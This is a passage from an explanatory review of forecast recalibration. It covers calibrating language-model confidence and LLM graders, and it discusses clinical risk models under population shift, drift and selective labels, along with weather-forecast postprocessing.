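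When a player's initial guess was not the best one, the share who ended with the best guess was at least 0.15 higher in the first two groups than in the third. The AI was equally well calibrated in all three groups, so calibration alone didn't determine how much it helped. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the groups saw different cards. The researchers compared games with the same initial result, but a player misled by an unlucky random sample is in a slightly different position from one misled by a systematic bias.

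Comparing the fourth group with the third is cleaner, because their cards had the same bias and only the AI's number differed. The researchers used games played by another 302 people to recalibrate the AI separately for four levels of the player's initial confidence. This nearly halved the maximum alignment error but raised the share of best final guesses by only about 0.02. The increase was similar whether or not players had started with the best guess, though the evidence for it was strong for those who had and weak for the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with finer bins or more data, but they haven't yet tested this.

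The players' final guesses depended on their own initial confidence as well as the AI's, which is reasonable, since they had seen 21 cards and the AI had information equivalent to only 13. On average, they were more likely to guess red when either confidence was higher, but they didn't combine the two as well as they could have. The best rule that follows this pattern would have been almost equally accurate in every group, whereas the accuracy of the players' final guesses differed more clearly. Most of the difference between the groups therefore came from how the players used the two numbers, not from a limit on how accurate such a rule could be.

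*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* cites earlier work which found that, in certain scenarios, people made better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones. This could happen if people give forecasts too little weight, because an exaggerated forecast would then move them closer to the right decision. But it would mislead anyone who took it at face value, so exaggeration would be risky when many people use the same forecast.

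Another option is to let software combine the two confidences. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* used data from two studies with human participants and found that an algorithm could learn a decision rule with lower expected regret if it assumed perfect alignment than if it did not. This held even when alignment was imperfect, as long as a weaker form of it was present.

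In the card game, the researchers can measure people's mistakes exactly because they know the contents of every pile. The game is much less informative about experts. The players needed no special knowledge, both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, and the players saw the right answer after every round. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and nobody knows the true probability that the patient has the disease. Researchers running a similar study in a hospital would have to estimate the best decision from outcomes, which would require many more cases.

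## Experiments on the confidence of language models

A language model produces text rather than a forecast, so anyone recalibrating its confidence must first choose a number to use as the forecast and an outcome to use as the label.

### Where the probability comes from

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers use four main sources of confidence:

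| Source | The forecast | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The average probability of the tokens in the answer, or the probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | Access to the token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes when asked how likely it is to be right | Only the model's text |
| Agreement | The share of repeated answers that match the most common one | Several answers to each question |
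| Probe | The output of a small linear model that reads the language model's internal activations | Access to the activations, and labels for training |

For a question with a known answer, the label is usually 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. When the model grades students' work, the label is 1 if its grade matches the human grade. When it predicts a future event, the label is 1 if the event happened.

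A token probability measures how likely the model was to write a token, which can be very different from the chance that the answer is right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference on mathematical word problems. For Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K problems, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer had an ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.053 for the average over the whole written solution. Once a model has made a mistake in its reasoning, it often writes the wrong final number with near certainty, but the token probabilities in the earlier steps still reflect some of its uncertainty.

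Asking a model how confident it is can work better than inferring its confidence from token probabilities or repeated answers. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade students' science answers. Stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five answers from the same model and 0.235 for token probabilities. Agreement did poorly because all five answers matched in about 90% of cases, whether or not the grade was right.

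These scores are uncorrected, so they don't show which source would be best after recalibration. For the larger models grading long chemistry answers, token probabilities had a higher ECE than stated confidence (0.250 against 0.150) but also a higher AUC (0.644 against 0.612). Isotonic regression can correct the calibration error but can add little to a source's ranking information.

### One answer or a success rate

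A model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next because it chooses tokens partly at random. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the chance that one answer is right from the model's success rate across repeated attempts at the question.

Let μ be the model's success rate on a question, s its confidence, and C the label of a single answer, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If s depends only on the question, the expected Brier score is the sum of (s − μ)² and an irreducible part, μ(1 − μ), which comes from the randomness of the answers. With a success rate of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.5, the two parts are 0.04 and 0.21. Yang and colleagues remove the irreducible part by scoring confidence against μ, which they estimate from 100 answers to each question.

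For a confidence based only on the question, the correctness of a single answer, C, and the success rate, μ, differ as targets only by noise, because C averages to μ. Isotonic regression fitted to single answers would approach the same curve as regression fitted to success rates, but it would need more questions. The noise can still change which confidence measure appears better. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, stated confidence predicted success rates better than a probe did, but judging by one answer per question would have favoured the probe in 12% of simulated trials.

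The distinction matters more when the confidence depends on the answer itself. Such a confidence can be high for a correct answer and low for a wrong answer to the same question. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs this, but deciding whether to send the question to the model at all requires the success rate.

### Stated confidence before and after isotonic regression

Yang and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on seven datasets of factual, mathematical and exam questions. They asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, then fitted isotonic regression on separate training questions. The table shows three of the results for Qwen3-8B, with Brier scores measured against the success rate.

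| Dataset | Average success rate | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier of a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60% | 0.276 | 0.028 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3% | 0.549 | 0.021 | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 21% | 0.521 | 0.175 | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.058 |

Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 19 of 21 cases across all models and datasets. In the two exceptions, the ECE was already below 0.015, so there was little to correct.

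Recalibration appears most successful on SimpleQA, mostly because of the low base rate of correct answers. The model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether its answers were right, with a rank correlation of 0.02 before recalibration and 0.04 after. A constant forecast of 3% would have had a Brier score of at most 0.030, compared with 0.027 for the recalibrated confidence. The recalibrated confidence shows that the model nearly always fails on such questions, which is useful to know but doesn't help anyone pick out the few correct answers.

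On TriviaQA, the probe had an ECE of 0.030, about the same as recalibrated stated confidence, but its Brier score was much lower because it better separated easy questions from hard ones. The best source of confidence also depends on the model. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated stated confidence beat the probe on most datasets, including TriviaQA, where it scored 0.081 against the probe's 0.103.

The AIME correction was less successful. Yang and colleagues fitted it on competitions from 1983 to 2023 and tested it on 90 problems from 2024 to 2026. The model may have found the older problems easier or seen more of them in training, and either would make the corrected confidences too high. With only 90 test problems, sampling noise also raises the binned ECE.

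### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling on mathematical questions

Ma and colleagues compared the two corrections on five open models and three datasets of word problems. The label was whether one generated answer was right. When the forecast was the average probability of the final-answer tokens, isotonic regression had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

That comparison was with temperature scaling, which has only one parameter. Ma and colleagues used Platt scaling, which has two, only when the forecast was the probability of "True". In those tests, isotonic regression had the lower ECE in six combinations and Platt scaling in eight, with one tie. The results favour isotonic regression over temperature scaling, but not over Platt scaling.

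The advantage also mostly disappears under the Brier score. The next table again uses the final-answer tokens. Its last column is the score of someone who ignores the model's confidence and always forecasts the model's accuracy on the test questions. GSMHard is a harder version of GSM8K.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature | Brier, isotonic | Brier, temperature | Brier, constant forecast |
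|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82% | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70% | 0.077 | 0.131 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

For Qwen3-4B, neither correction beat the constant forecast. The model gave nearly every final answer a probability close to 1, so these probabilities held very little information about which answers were right, and a correction could do little more than match how often the model was right overall. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE on GSMHard by 74%, but its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the constant one. Judged only by ECE, the study's main metric, isotonic regression would have looked like a clear improvement.

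### How many labels are enough

In a test with Llama-3.1-8B and the final-answer tokens, Ma and colleagues found that 50 labels were enough to reduce the ECE substantially on all three datasets. The full held-out sets contained 700 to 7,473 problems.

On GSMHard the model was right 35% of the time, but its confidence was so high that the ECE was 0.62. Checking 50 answers and then always forecasting the share that were right would typically give an ECE of about 0.05. Most of the available reduction in ECE therefore comes from learning a single average, which takes few labels. Learning how accuracy varies with confidence takes many more, and the ECE curve can't show when that learning begins because most of the drop comes from learning the average.

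GSMHard needed fewer labels than the two easier datasets. Ma and colleagues explain that a small random sample from an easy dataset contains few errors. In 50 answers, Llama-3.1-8B would make about 9 mistakes on GSM8K and 32 on GSMHard. The researchers suggest sampling more of the wrong answers when labels are scarce. But a correction fitted to such a sample would overestimate the error rate unless the forecaster gives the wrong answers less weight when fitting.

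### Using a correction on other questions

A company might fit a correction on one set of questions and then apply it to everything its users ask. Ma and colleagues tested this by applying corrections to other datasets and models without refitting them. The table gives the ECE of the final-answer token probabilities on the target data.

| Isotonic regression fitted on | Applied to | ECE uncorrected | ECE with this correction | ECE if fitted on the target |
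|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.056 |

Corrections fitted on the easier dataset improved forecasts on the harder one, but those fitted on the harder dataset made forecasts on the easier one worse. This is probably because a correction mainly carries over the accuracy of the dataset it was fitted on. The model is right 82% of the time on the easier dataset and 35% of the time on the harder one. Lowering near-certain forecasts to about 80% therefore helps on the harder dataset, though they remain much too high, while lowering them to about 35% leaves them far too low on the easier one.

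Applying a correction fitted on one model to another can be even worse, as the last row shows. Qwen's answer tokens almost always had probabilities near 1, so a slightly lower value may have been a strong sign of error. Such values are ordinary for Llama, so the correction probably gave many correct answers low confidence.

The probes in Yang and colleagues' study show the same dependence on the success rate. A probe trained on SimpleQA, where gpt-oss-20b succeeds 4% of the time, had a Brier score of 0.853 on GSM8K, where the model succeeds 96% of the time. A constant forecast of 4% would score about the same on GSM8K. A probe trained and tested on GSM8K scored 0.029.

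A probe can sometimes detect that questions have become harder. One trained on TriviaQA, where the model answers 65% of questions correctly, scored 0.089 on SimpleQA, whereas a constant forecast of 65% would have scored at least 0.37. A correction that uses only the confidence cannot detect such a change unless the confidence itself falls. Before using a correction on new kinds of questions, it is therefore worth labelling at least a few dozen of them to check the average.

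### Changing the model instead of its output

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) change the model itself to make its confidence more reliable. They start from the idea that a model should be less confident when a question has more than one meaning.

To find how a model represents ambiguity, they compare its activations for pairs of sentences such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". The average difference in activations between the ambiguous and clear sentences gives a direction, which they use in two ways. Steering adds this direction to the activations while the model is answering. Their training method, DART, fine-tunes the model on questions with known answers and penalises changes to its activations outside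 the ambiguity directions. The penalty is strongest for questions the model already answers well.

The following results are for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions. Smooth ECE replaces the bins in ECE with averages over nearby forecasts. AUC-EURO measures how useful the model's confidence is for decisions, relative to an ideal decision maker, and higher is better.

| Version of the model | Smooth ECE | AUC-EURO |
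|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.543 | 0.540 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. The ambiguity directions reduced the calibration error further but made the confidence barely more useful on this dataset.

Nikas and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression to the different versions. Each method greatly reduced the original model's calibration error without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and DART often helped further after recalibration, though the gains were not always additive. The gain in AUC-EURO from steering persisted in only one of the seven models.

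This is a good test of whether a new method does more than recalibration could. An increasing correction can fix overconfidence but can't change the order of the forecasts, so any advantage that remains after it must come largely from better answers or from better separation of right answers from wrong ones. However, the comparison somewhat favours the fine-tuned versions, because they also learned from about 5,000 labelled questions. The study doesn't test the alternative of using those labels to train a probe.

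### Aligning language-model graders with experts

Isotonic regression can also correct grades. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) compared the diagnoses of ten language models with doctors' routine diagnoses at a public hospital in South Africa in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. This required more than 10,000 evaluations, far too many for experts, so three of the ten models also graded all the diagnoses from 1 to 5 against an expert panel's diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues found no sign that a grader favoured its own diagnoses.

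The graders were about one point stricter than the experts. To correct this, Bassett and colleagues used 330 diagnoses that the experts had also scored. They fitted a separate isotonic regression for each grader and each of four qualities, such as accuracy and patient safety. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) similarly fits isotonic regression to human scores of summaries and other generated text, separately for each grader and dataset, before combining the graders.

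The correction removed the average difference but also compressed the scores. Before the correction, average composite scores ranged from 2.39, for the hospital's diagnoses on a set of disputed cases, to 3.35, for the best model. Afterwards, they ranged from 3.50 to 4.01. The gap between the lowest and highest scores shrank from 29% to 13% of the highest score, while the order of the ten models stayed the same.

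Bassett and colleagues attribute the compression to the upper limit of 5, which leaves little room for good scores to rise. Isotonic regression probably contributes too, because it replaces each grade with the average expert score for diagnoses with similar grades. The graders agreed only moderately with the experts, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.68. Diagnoses with very low grades therefore often received middling expert scores, so the averages vary less than the experts' own scores.

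Isotonic regression gives all diagnoses with the same grade the same score, which is an average of expert scores. This is correct for estimating a model's average score but misleading for counting dangerous diagnoses, which are those scoring below 2.5. Suppose a grader gives its lowest grade to ten diagnoses, and the experts score four of them 2 and the other six 4. Isotonic regression gives all ten a score of 3.2, so none is counted as dangerous, although the experts considered four of them dangerous.

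Something like this may have happened in the study. With the raw grades, 10% to 18% of the models' diagnoses and at least 20% of the hospital's fell below the safety cutoff of 2. With the corrected grades and a cutoff of 2.5, at most 2% did for each model and for the hospital. Part of the drop is due to the new cutoff, which Bassett and colleagues note is stricter than the original. A better way to count dangerous cases would be to fit isotonic regression to a yes-or-no label for whether the experts gave a score of 2 or less. In the example, each diagnosis would then get a probability of 0.4, and the expected number of dangerous ones would be four, the correct number.

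The expert scores are also imperfect labels. More senior doctors made new diagnoses in 20 cases where the models and the expert panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels when judged against these new diagnoses. These cases were far from typical, but they show that aligning a grader with experts can also make it reproduce their mistakes.

### Decisions and future events

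Few of these experiments measured what anyone would gain from a better-calibrated language model. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues came close when they asked how much grading a school could leave to a model if at most 10% of the automated grades may be wrong. Using the larger models' stated confidence, the school could automate 31% of the grading for one set of short science answers but only 4% for the long chemistry answers. An increasing correction can't raise these shares, because they depend only on the order of the forecasts. It could help the school find the right cutoff, which is hard to guess when 86% of the stated confidences and token probabilities are above 0.8.

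Yang and colleagues tested a decision in which the numbers themselves matter. A model has a fixed total number of attempts to share among many questions, and a question counts as solved if any attempt is right. If its success rate is p and it has already been allotted k attempts, one more raises the chance of solving it by

p(1 − p)^k.

A second attempt raises the chance of solving a question by 0.25 when the success rate is 0.5, but by only 0.09 when it is 0.9. If a model's stated confidence is 0.9 on questions it solves half the time, allocating attempts by that confidence would give those questions too few. In the experiments, allocating attempts by stated confidence or a probe often solved more problems than giving every question the same number. But Yang and colleagues used the stated confidence without isotonic regression, so the results don't show how much recalibration would have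 helped.

None of these studies recalibrates forecasts of future events, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by June. The method would be the same: collect the model's forecasts for questions that have since been settled, and fit isotonic regression to the outcomes. The labels are harder to get right, though. If the training data include news from after the event, the model may have learned the outcome, and a correction fitted to such questions would make its real forecasts overconfident. Many questions also depend on the same event. Two hundred questions about one election provide much less evidence than two hundred unrelated ones, and a correction fitted to them could mostly reflect how that election turned out. A fair test would fit the correction on questions settled before a certain date and evaluate it on forecasts made after that date.

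## Recalibrated forecasts in use

Nearly every guarantee for recalibration assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones. A hospital that fits a correction to last year's patients and applies it to next year's can't be sure that the two groups are alike.

### Three ways a population can change

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, treats the possible changes as separate hypotheses because they call for different repairs:

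- **Changed base rate (label shift):** the event becomes more or less common, but cases with the event look the same as before, and so do cases without it.
- **Changed features (covariate shift):** the mix of cases changes, but the same features still carry the same probability.
- **Changed link:** the same features now carry a different probability. For example, *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* found that a risk tool for a kidney disease overestimated risk once patients had better drugs.

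Suppose a hospital fits a correction to 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. The corrected forecast is 50% for 320 patients, of whom 160 are ill, and 5.9% for the other 680, of whom 40 are ill. Later, only 10% of patients have the disease. Whether the correction still works depends on the reason for the fall:

| Situation | Patients per 1,000 with a 50% forecast | True frequency among them | True frequency among the rest |
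|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, 20% ill | 320 | 50% | 5.9% |
| Changed base rate, 10% ill | 260 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Changed features, 10% ill | 93 | 50% | 5.9% |
| Changed link (every risk halves), 10% ill | 320 | 25% | 2.9% |

In the base-rate row, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones still get the high forecast, but there are now 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones. The high forecast goes to 80 ill and 180 healthy patients, so 31% of those who get it are ill. The average forecast is 17%, although only 10% of patients are ill. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 40% would treat all 260 patients with the high forecast, but treating none of them would be better because 31% is below the threshold.

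If the hospital knows the new base rate, it can repair this error by multiplying the odds of every forecast by

(0.1 / 0.9) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 4/9.

A forecast of 50% has odds of 1, which become 4/9, or a probability of 31%. It is sometimes possible to estimate the new base rate without new labels, the task that *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses. Here, 26% of patients have a high forecast, and solving 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.26 for the new base rate b gives 10%. But this assumes the change is a label shift. With the changed link, 32% of patients have a high forecast, so the equation gives the old base rate of 20% and the hospital would not detect the change. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) offers a partial check, because label shift leaves the AUC unchanged and a different AUC therefore rules out label shift.

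In the table, a change in the features does not affect the correction only because all patients with the same forecast have the same risk. In the earlier rain example, the forecast of 0.4 covers equal numbers of spring and autumn days, with a true chance of rain of 0.1 in spring and 0.3 in autumn. If three quarters of these days were in autumn, it would rain on 25% of them instead of 20%, and the old correction would be wrong even though the weather in each season had not changed. This kind of change is therefore more likely to make the correction wrong for a model with a large grouping loss.

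A change in the link between features and outcomes is the hardest to repair. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied models that answer when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. After a change in the base rate, reweighting could restore the precision of the accepted answers, although the models then answered fewer requests. When only the link changed, the forecaster could not detect the problem from the features and needed fresh labels. Monitoring detected a small change of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections for image classifiers worked well on ordinary and mildly corrupted images, but could make calibration worse when the corruption was severe.

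### A cancer model in a new city

The COLOFIT model estimates the risk of colorectal cancer in patients with bowel symptoms. It combines a test for blood in the stool (FIT) with age, sex and two blood measurements. Researchers developed it on 34,435 patients in Nottingham, hoping to reduce urgent referrals. In *External validation of the COLOFIT colorectal cancer risk prediction model*, Tamm, Shine and colleagues (2025) applied it to 51,477 patients in Oxfordshire who took the test between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 659 were diagnosed with cancer within 180 days.

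The model predicted about 434 cancers, but there were 1.52 times as many. This ratio varied over time and was 1.09 in the best period.

Oxfordshire's lower cancer rate (1.28%, against 1.55% in Nottingham) can't explain why the forecasts were too low, because under label shift it would have made them too high. Only 12% of the Oxfordshire patients had a positive FIT result, against 22.4% in Nottingham. Doctors in Oxfordshire at first reserved the test for patients with low-risk symptoms. Its laboratory also used a different analyser, and until mid-2021 most samples arrived in pots that did not protect them from degrading. If the same amount of bleeding produced a lower reading, the model would have underestimated the risk.

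The usual rule in the UK is to refer patients with a FIT result of at least 10 µg/g. In this group, 6,194 people met that threshold. Tamm and colleagues looked for the COLOFIT cutoff that would catch the same number of cancers. That cutoff reduced referrals by 8%, or about 500 people over seven years. In separate periods, the change ranged from 23% fewer referrals to 2% more.

The finding that COLOFIT missed no additional cancers relies on a cutoff that the researchers chose after seeing who had cancer. A hospital has to choose its cutoff in advance, so Tamm and colleagues also simulated real use by taking each period's cutoff from the period before. The 8% figure depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it is weak evidence about calibration. Calibration matters if a hospital adopts Nottingham's cutoff without local data, because forecasts that are too low would put some patients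 with cancer below it.

Recalibration can remove an average error without greatly changing decisions. In *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026) took a model built to predict falls in older people and tested it on 32,410 adults under 66. Falls were 1.60 times as common as predicted. Fitting an intercept and slope brought the ratio to 1.00, which was inevitable because the researchers fitted and checked the correction on the same patients. Net benefit rose only slightly at thresholds of 10% to 25%. Only 2% of these adults had a fall, so most forecasts were probably well below 10% before and after the correction.

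### Drift over the years

A model can become miscalibrated over time even if it is used in the same place. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Recalibrating the forecasts only once, in 2001, would not have kept them accurate.

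Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models over a decade at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained the models on operations performed in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covered 1.74 million operations. They left one version of each model unchanged. Software monitored the other version for rising calibration error and, when it detected any, selected the simplest adequate correction.

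All three frozen models drifted. The software recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, which kept their calibration stable. Under a fixed annual schedule, some corrections would have come late and others would have been unnecessary.

The effect on decisions was less clear. Recalibration did not restore the accuracy of the mortality and pneumonia models. It did restore the readmission model's accuracy, but sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients whom the model flagged, fell below its original level. This was probably because readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of cases, so recalibration lowered the forecasts and fewer patients exceeded the 8.8% threshold. Flagging fewer patients would be right if the threshold reflected the consequences of acting, but Davis and colleagues had chosen it to balance two kinds of error in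 the 2013 data. About 91% of the patients were men, and recalibrating the pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men than for women.

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, compared ways of updating a model when new labels are scarce. They fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it to four later surveys, up to 2023. The score's AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. The researchers then tried three updates:

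- intercept recalibration, which adds one constant to the log-odds of every forecast
- intercept and slope recalibration, which is Platt scaling on the log-odds
- refitting the whole model

With 250 new labels, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. About 10% of students reported an attempt, so 250 labels contain around 25 positive cases, far too few to re-estimate the effects of 14 predictors. Intercept recalibration met the researchers' standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 labels, depending on the survey, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000 labels.

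One constant was enough here because the ranking was still accurate. However, the score described attempts in the previous year, so it was not a forecast, and the 2023 survey had a response rate of only 35.4%. Still, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, a study of other clinical models, also supports modest updates. It found that frequent recalibration performed better than the other strategies and was the least sensitive to the choice of schedule.

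### Weather forecasts

Weather services have been correcting forecasts for much longer. Their ensembles, produced by running a model repeatedly, tend to have systematic biases and the wrong spread. According to the review *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), the first operational corrections were simple linear regressions, dating back to work published in 1959 and 1972.

Hemri, Scheuerer and colleagues (2015), in *Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts*, examined forecasts of temperature, rain and wind from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) between January 2002 and March 2014. They corrected the forecasts separately for each weather station with a method called EMOS. For temperature, EMOS typically issues a normal distribution with

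mean = a + b · (ensemble mean), variance = c + d · (ensemble variance),

and chooses a, b, c and d to minimise the CRPS of recent forecasts. Richardson, Hemri and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts*, report that it gave the best results of the methods they tried.

The corrected forecasts had a better average CRPS than the raw ones. Hemri and colleagues expected this advantage to shrink as the weather model improved, but it stayed almost constant over the twelve years, so the improved model's forecasts still needed recalibration. The CRPS depends on refinement as well as calibration, so the advantage doesn't measure calibration alone.

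*Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) evaluates rain forecasts for northern tropical Africa in the monsoon seasons from 2007 to 2014. The raw ECMWF forecasts were unreliable and scored worse than climatology. Postprocessing made them reliable, but they were typically still no better than climatology. One would expect this if the ensemble contained little information about where rain would fall.

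The same study comes closest to measuring users' losses. It plots the average score for every threshold a user might have, which shows what users would have lost by following the forecasts exactly. Nobody recorded what farmers or other users actually did or lost.

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. At short range, chances of rain between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% were not, and the forecasts were biased towards rain overall. The poor calibration at low probabilities matters more to someone who takes an umbrella at a 10% chance of rain than to someone who cancels a picnic at 50%.

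Combining forecasts can also undo calibration. If two calibrated forecasts both give a 70% chance of rain for different reasons, the combined evidence may justify more than 70%, but their average is still 70%. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) reports errors in reliability when an operational system blended an AI model with conventional ones. It notes that a final recalibration could correct these errors, though the system did not yet include one.

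### Late and missing labels

A weather service can check today's forecast by tomorrow, but Tamm and colleagues had to wait 180 days for each label. They excluded patients with less follow-up than that. Including recent patients as soon as they were diagnosed would have exaggerated the cancer rate, because patients without cancer can be counted only after the full 180 days. A correction based on such labels is at least six months out of date, and for a ten-year risk of heart disease the delay is ten years.

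Some labels are never observed. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a judge learns whether defendants reoffend while awaiting trial only if they are free. Machine-learning researchers call these selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects them to verification bias, which arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they choose to test. Medical statisticians have studied this bias since at least 1983.

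Suppose 100 patients have a forecast of 30%, and 30 of them are ill. Doctors suspect the disease in 40 patients, of whom 26 are ill, and test them all. They test only 15 of the other 60 and find one ill. Among the 55 patients with a result, 27 are ill, or 49%, so the calibrated forecast looks much too low. Isotonic regression on these labels would raise it to 49%, which is too high for the full group of 100.

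If the doctors recorded their suspicions, the hospital can correct the bias by counting each of the 15 unsuspected patients who were tested as four, which gives an estimate of (26 + 4 · 1) / 100 = 30%. In the simulations of *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), this kind of weighting recovered the true calibration curve. No weighting would help if the doctors had tested none of the unsuspected patients. A similar problem arises when a model's decisions determine which cases get labeled. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the model accepts only one type of case, so retraining on accepted cases can't reveal that it was wrong about the others.

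### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Unlike rain, a patient's outcome may depend on the forecast. If a high predicted risk of a heart attack leads to effective treatment, fewer patients have heart attacks, and a model that accurately predicted their untreated risk appears to overestimate it. Recalibrating the model to the new outcomes would lower its forecasts, and doctors might then stop treating the people who benefited.

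Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 patients in California for ten years. None had recently taken statins, which lower cholesterol, but 48.8% were prescribed them at least once during the study. Among patients whose risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease was 7.5% to 10% according to the PREVENT model, the average forecast was 8.6%, close to the observed rate of 8.1%. But the observed rate was 13.5% among those who never took statins and 6.1% among those who did. Lee and colleagues warn that doctors who read the forecast as the risk without treatment may prescribe statins to too few people.

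The study doesn't show that statins caused all of this difference. Doctors chose whom to treat, and patients counted as treated only if they filled a prescription before any heart attack or stroke. Someone who had a heart attack in the first month would usually be counted as untreated, which raises the untreated group's rate even if statins do nothing.

A model can score better after deployment because its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted survival. Suppose that, when everyone received it, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% of those with slow-growing ones survived six months. The hospital stops treating the fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, and survival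 in that group falls to 20%. If the groups are equally large, the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the patients with the lower predicted survival now do even worse. The 40% forecast is now too high, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. Recalibrating the forecast to 20% would remove that warning, but patients with fast-growing tumours would still go without a treatment that helps them.

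Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions. If the same forecasts match the outcomes both times, the outcomes haven't changed. Such a model can still be useful when other things matter besides the predicted outcome. For example, it could spare patients the side effects of a futile treatment while leaving survival unchanged.

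Retraining can fail for the same reason as recalibration. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports a simulation with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. A model retrained once after doctors had acted on its forecasts lost 9% to 39% of its specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. The retrained model presumably learned that patients with dangerous signs often survive, but not that treatment was the reason.

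### How often studies measure decisions

Most published studies of clinical models do not evaluate how useful the models are for decisions. *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community* found that calibration was assessed for 11 of 33 models. It found a decision analysis for one tool and no studies of clinical impact. In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, 9 of 45 studies analysed calibration explicitly. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* found decision analyses in 3 of 26 studies, and *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* found that clinical utility was assessed for 10 of 103 models. These four reviews cover only a few diseases, but none provides evidence that studies routinely evaluate usefulness for decisions.

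Even these decision analyses usually calculate net benefit from old records, assuming that doctors would follow the threshold and that treatment would work as expected. Ma, Jia and Zhang did not do a decision analysis because they had no basis in their surveys for choosing a threshold or weighing the two kinds of error.

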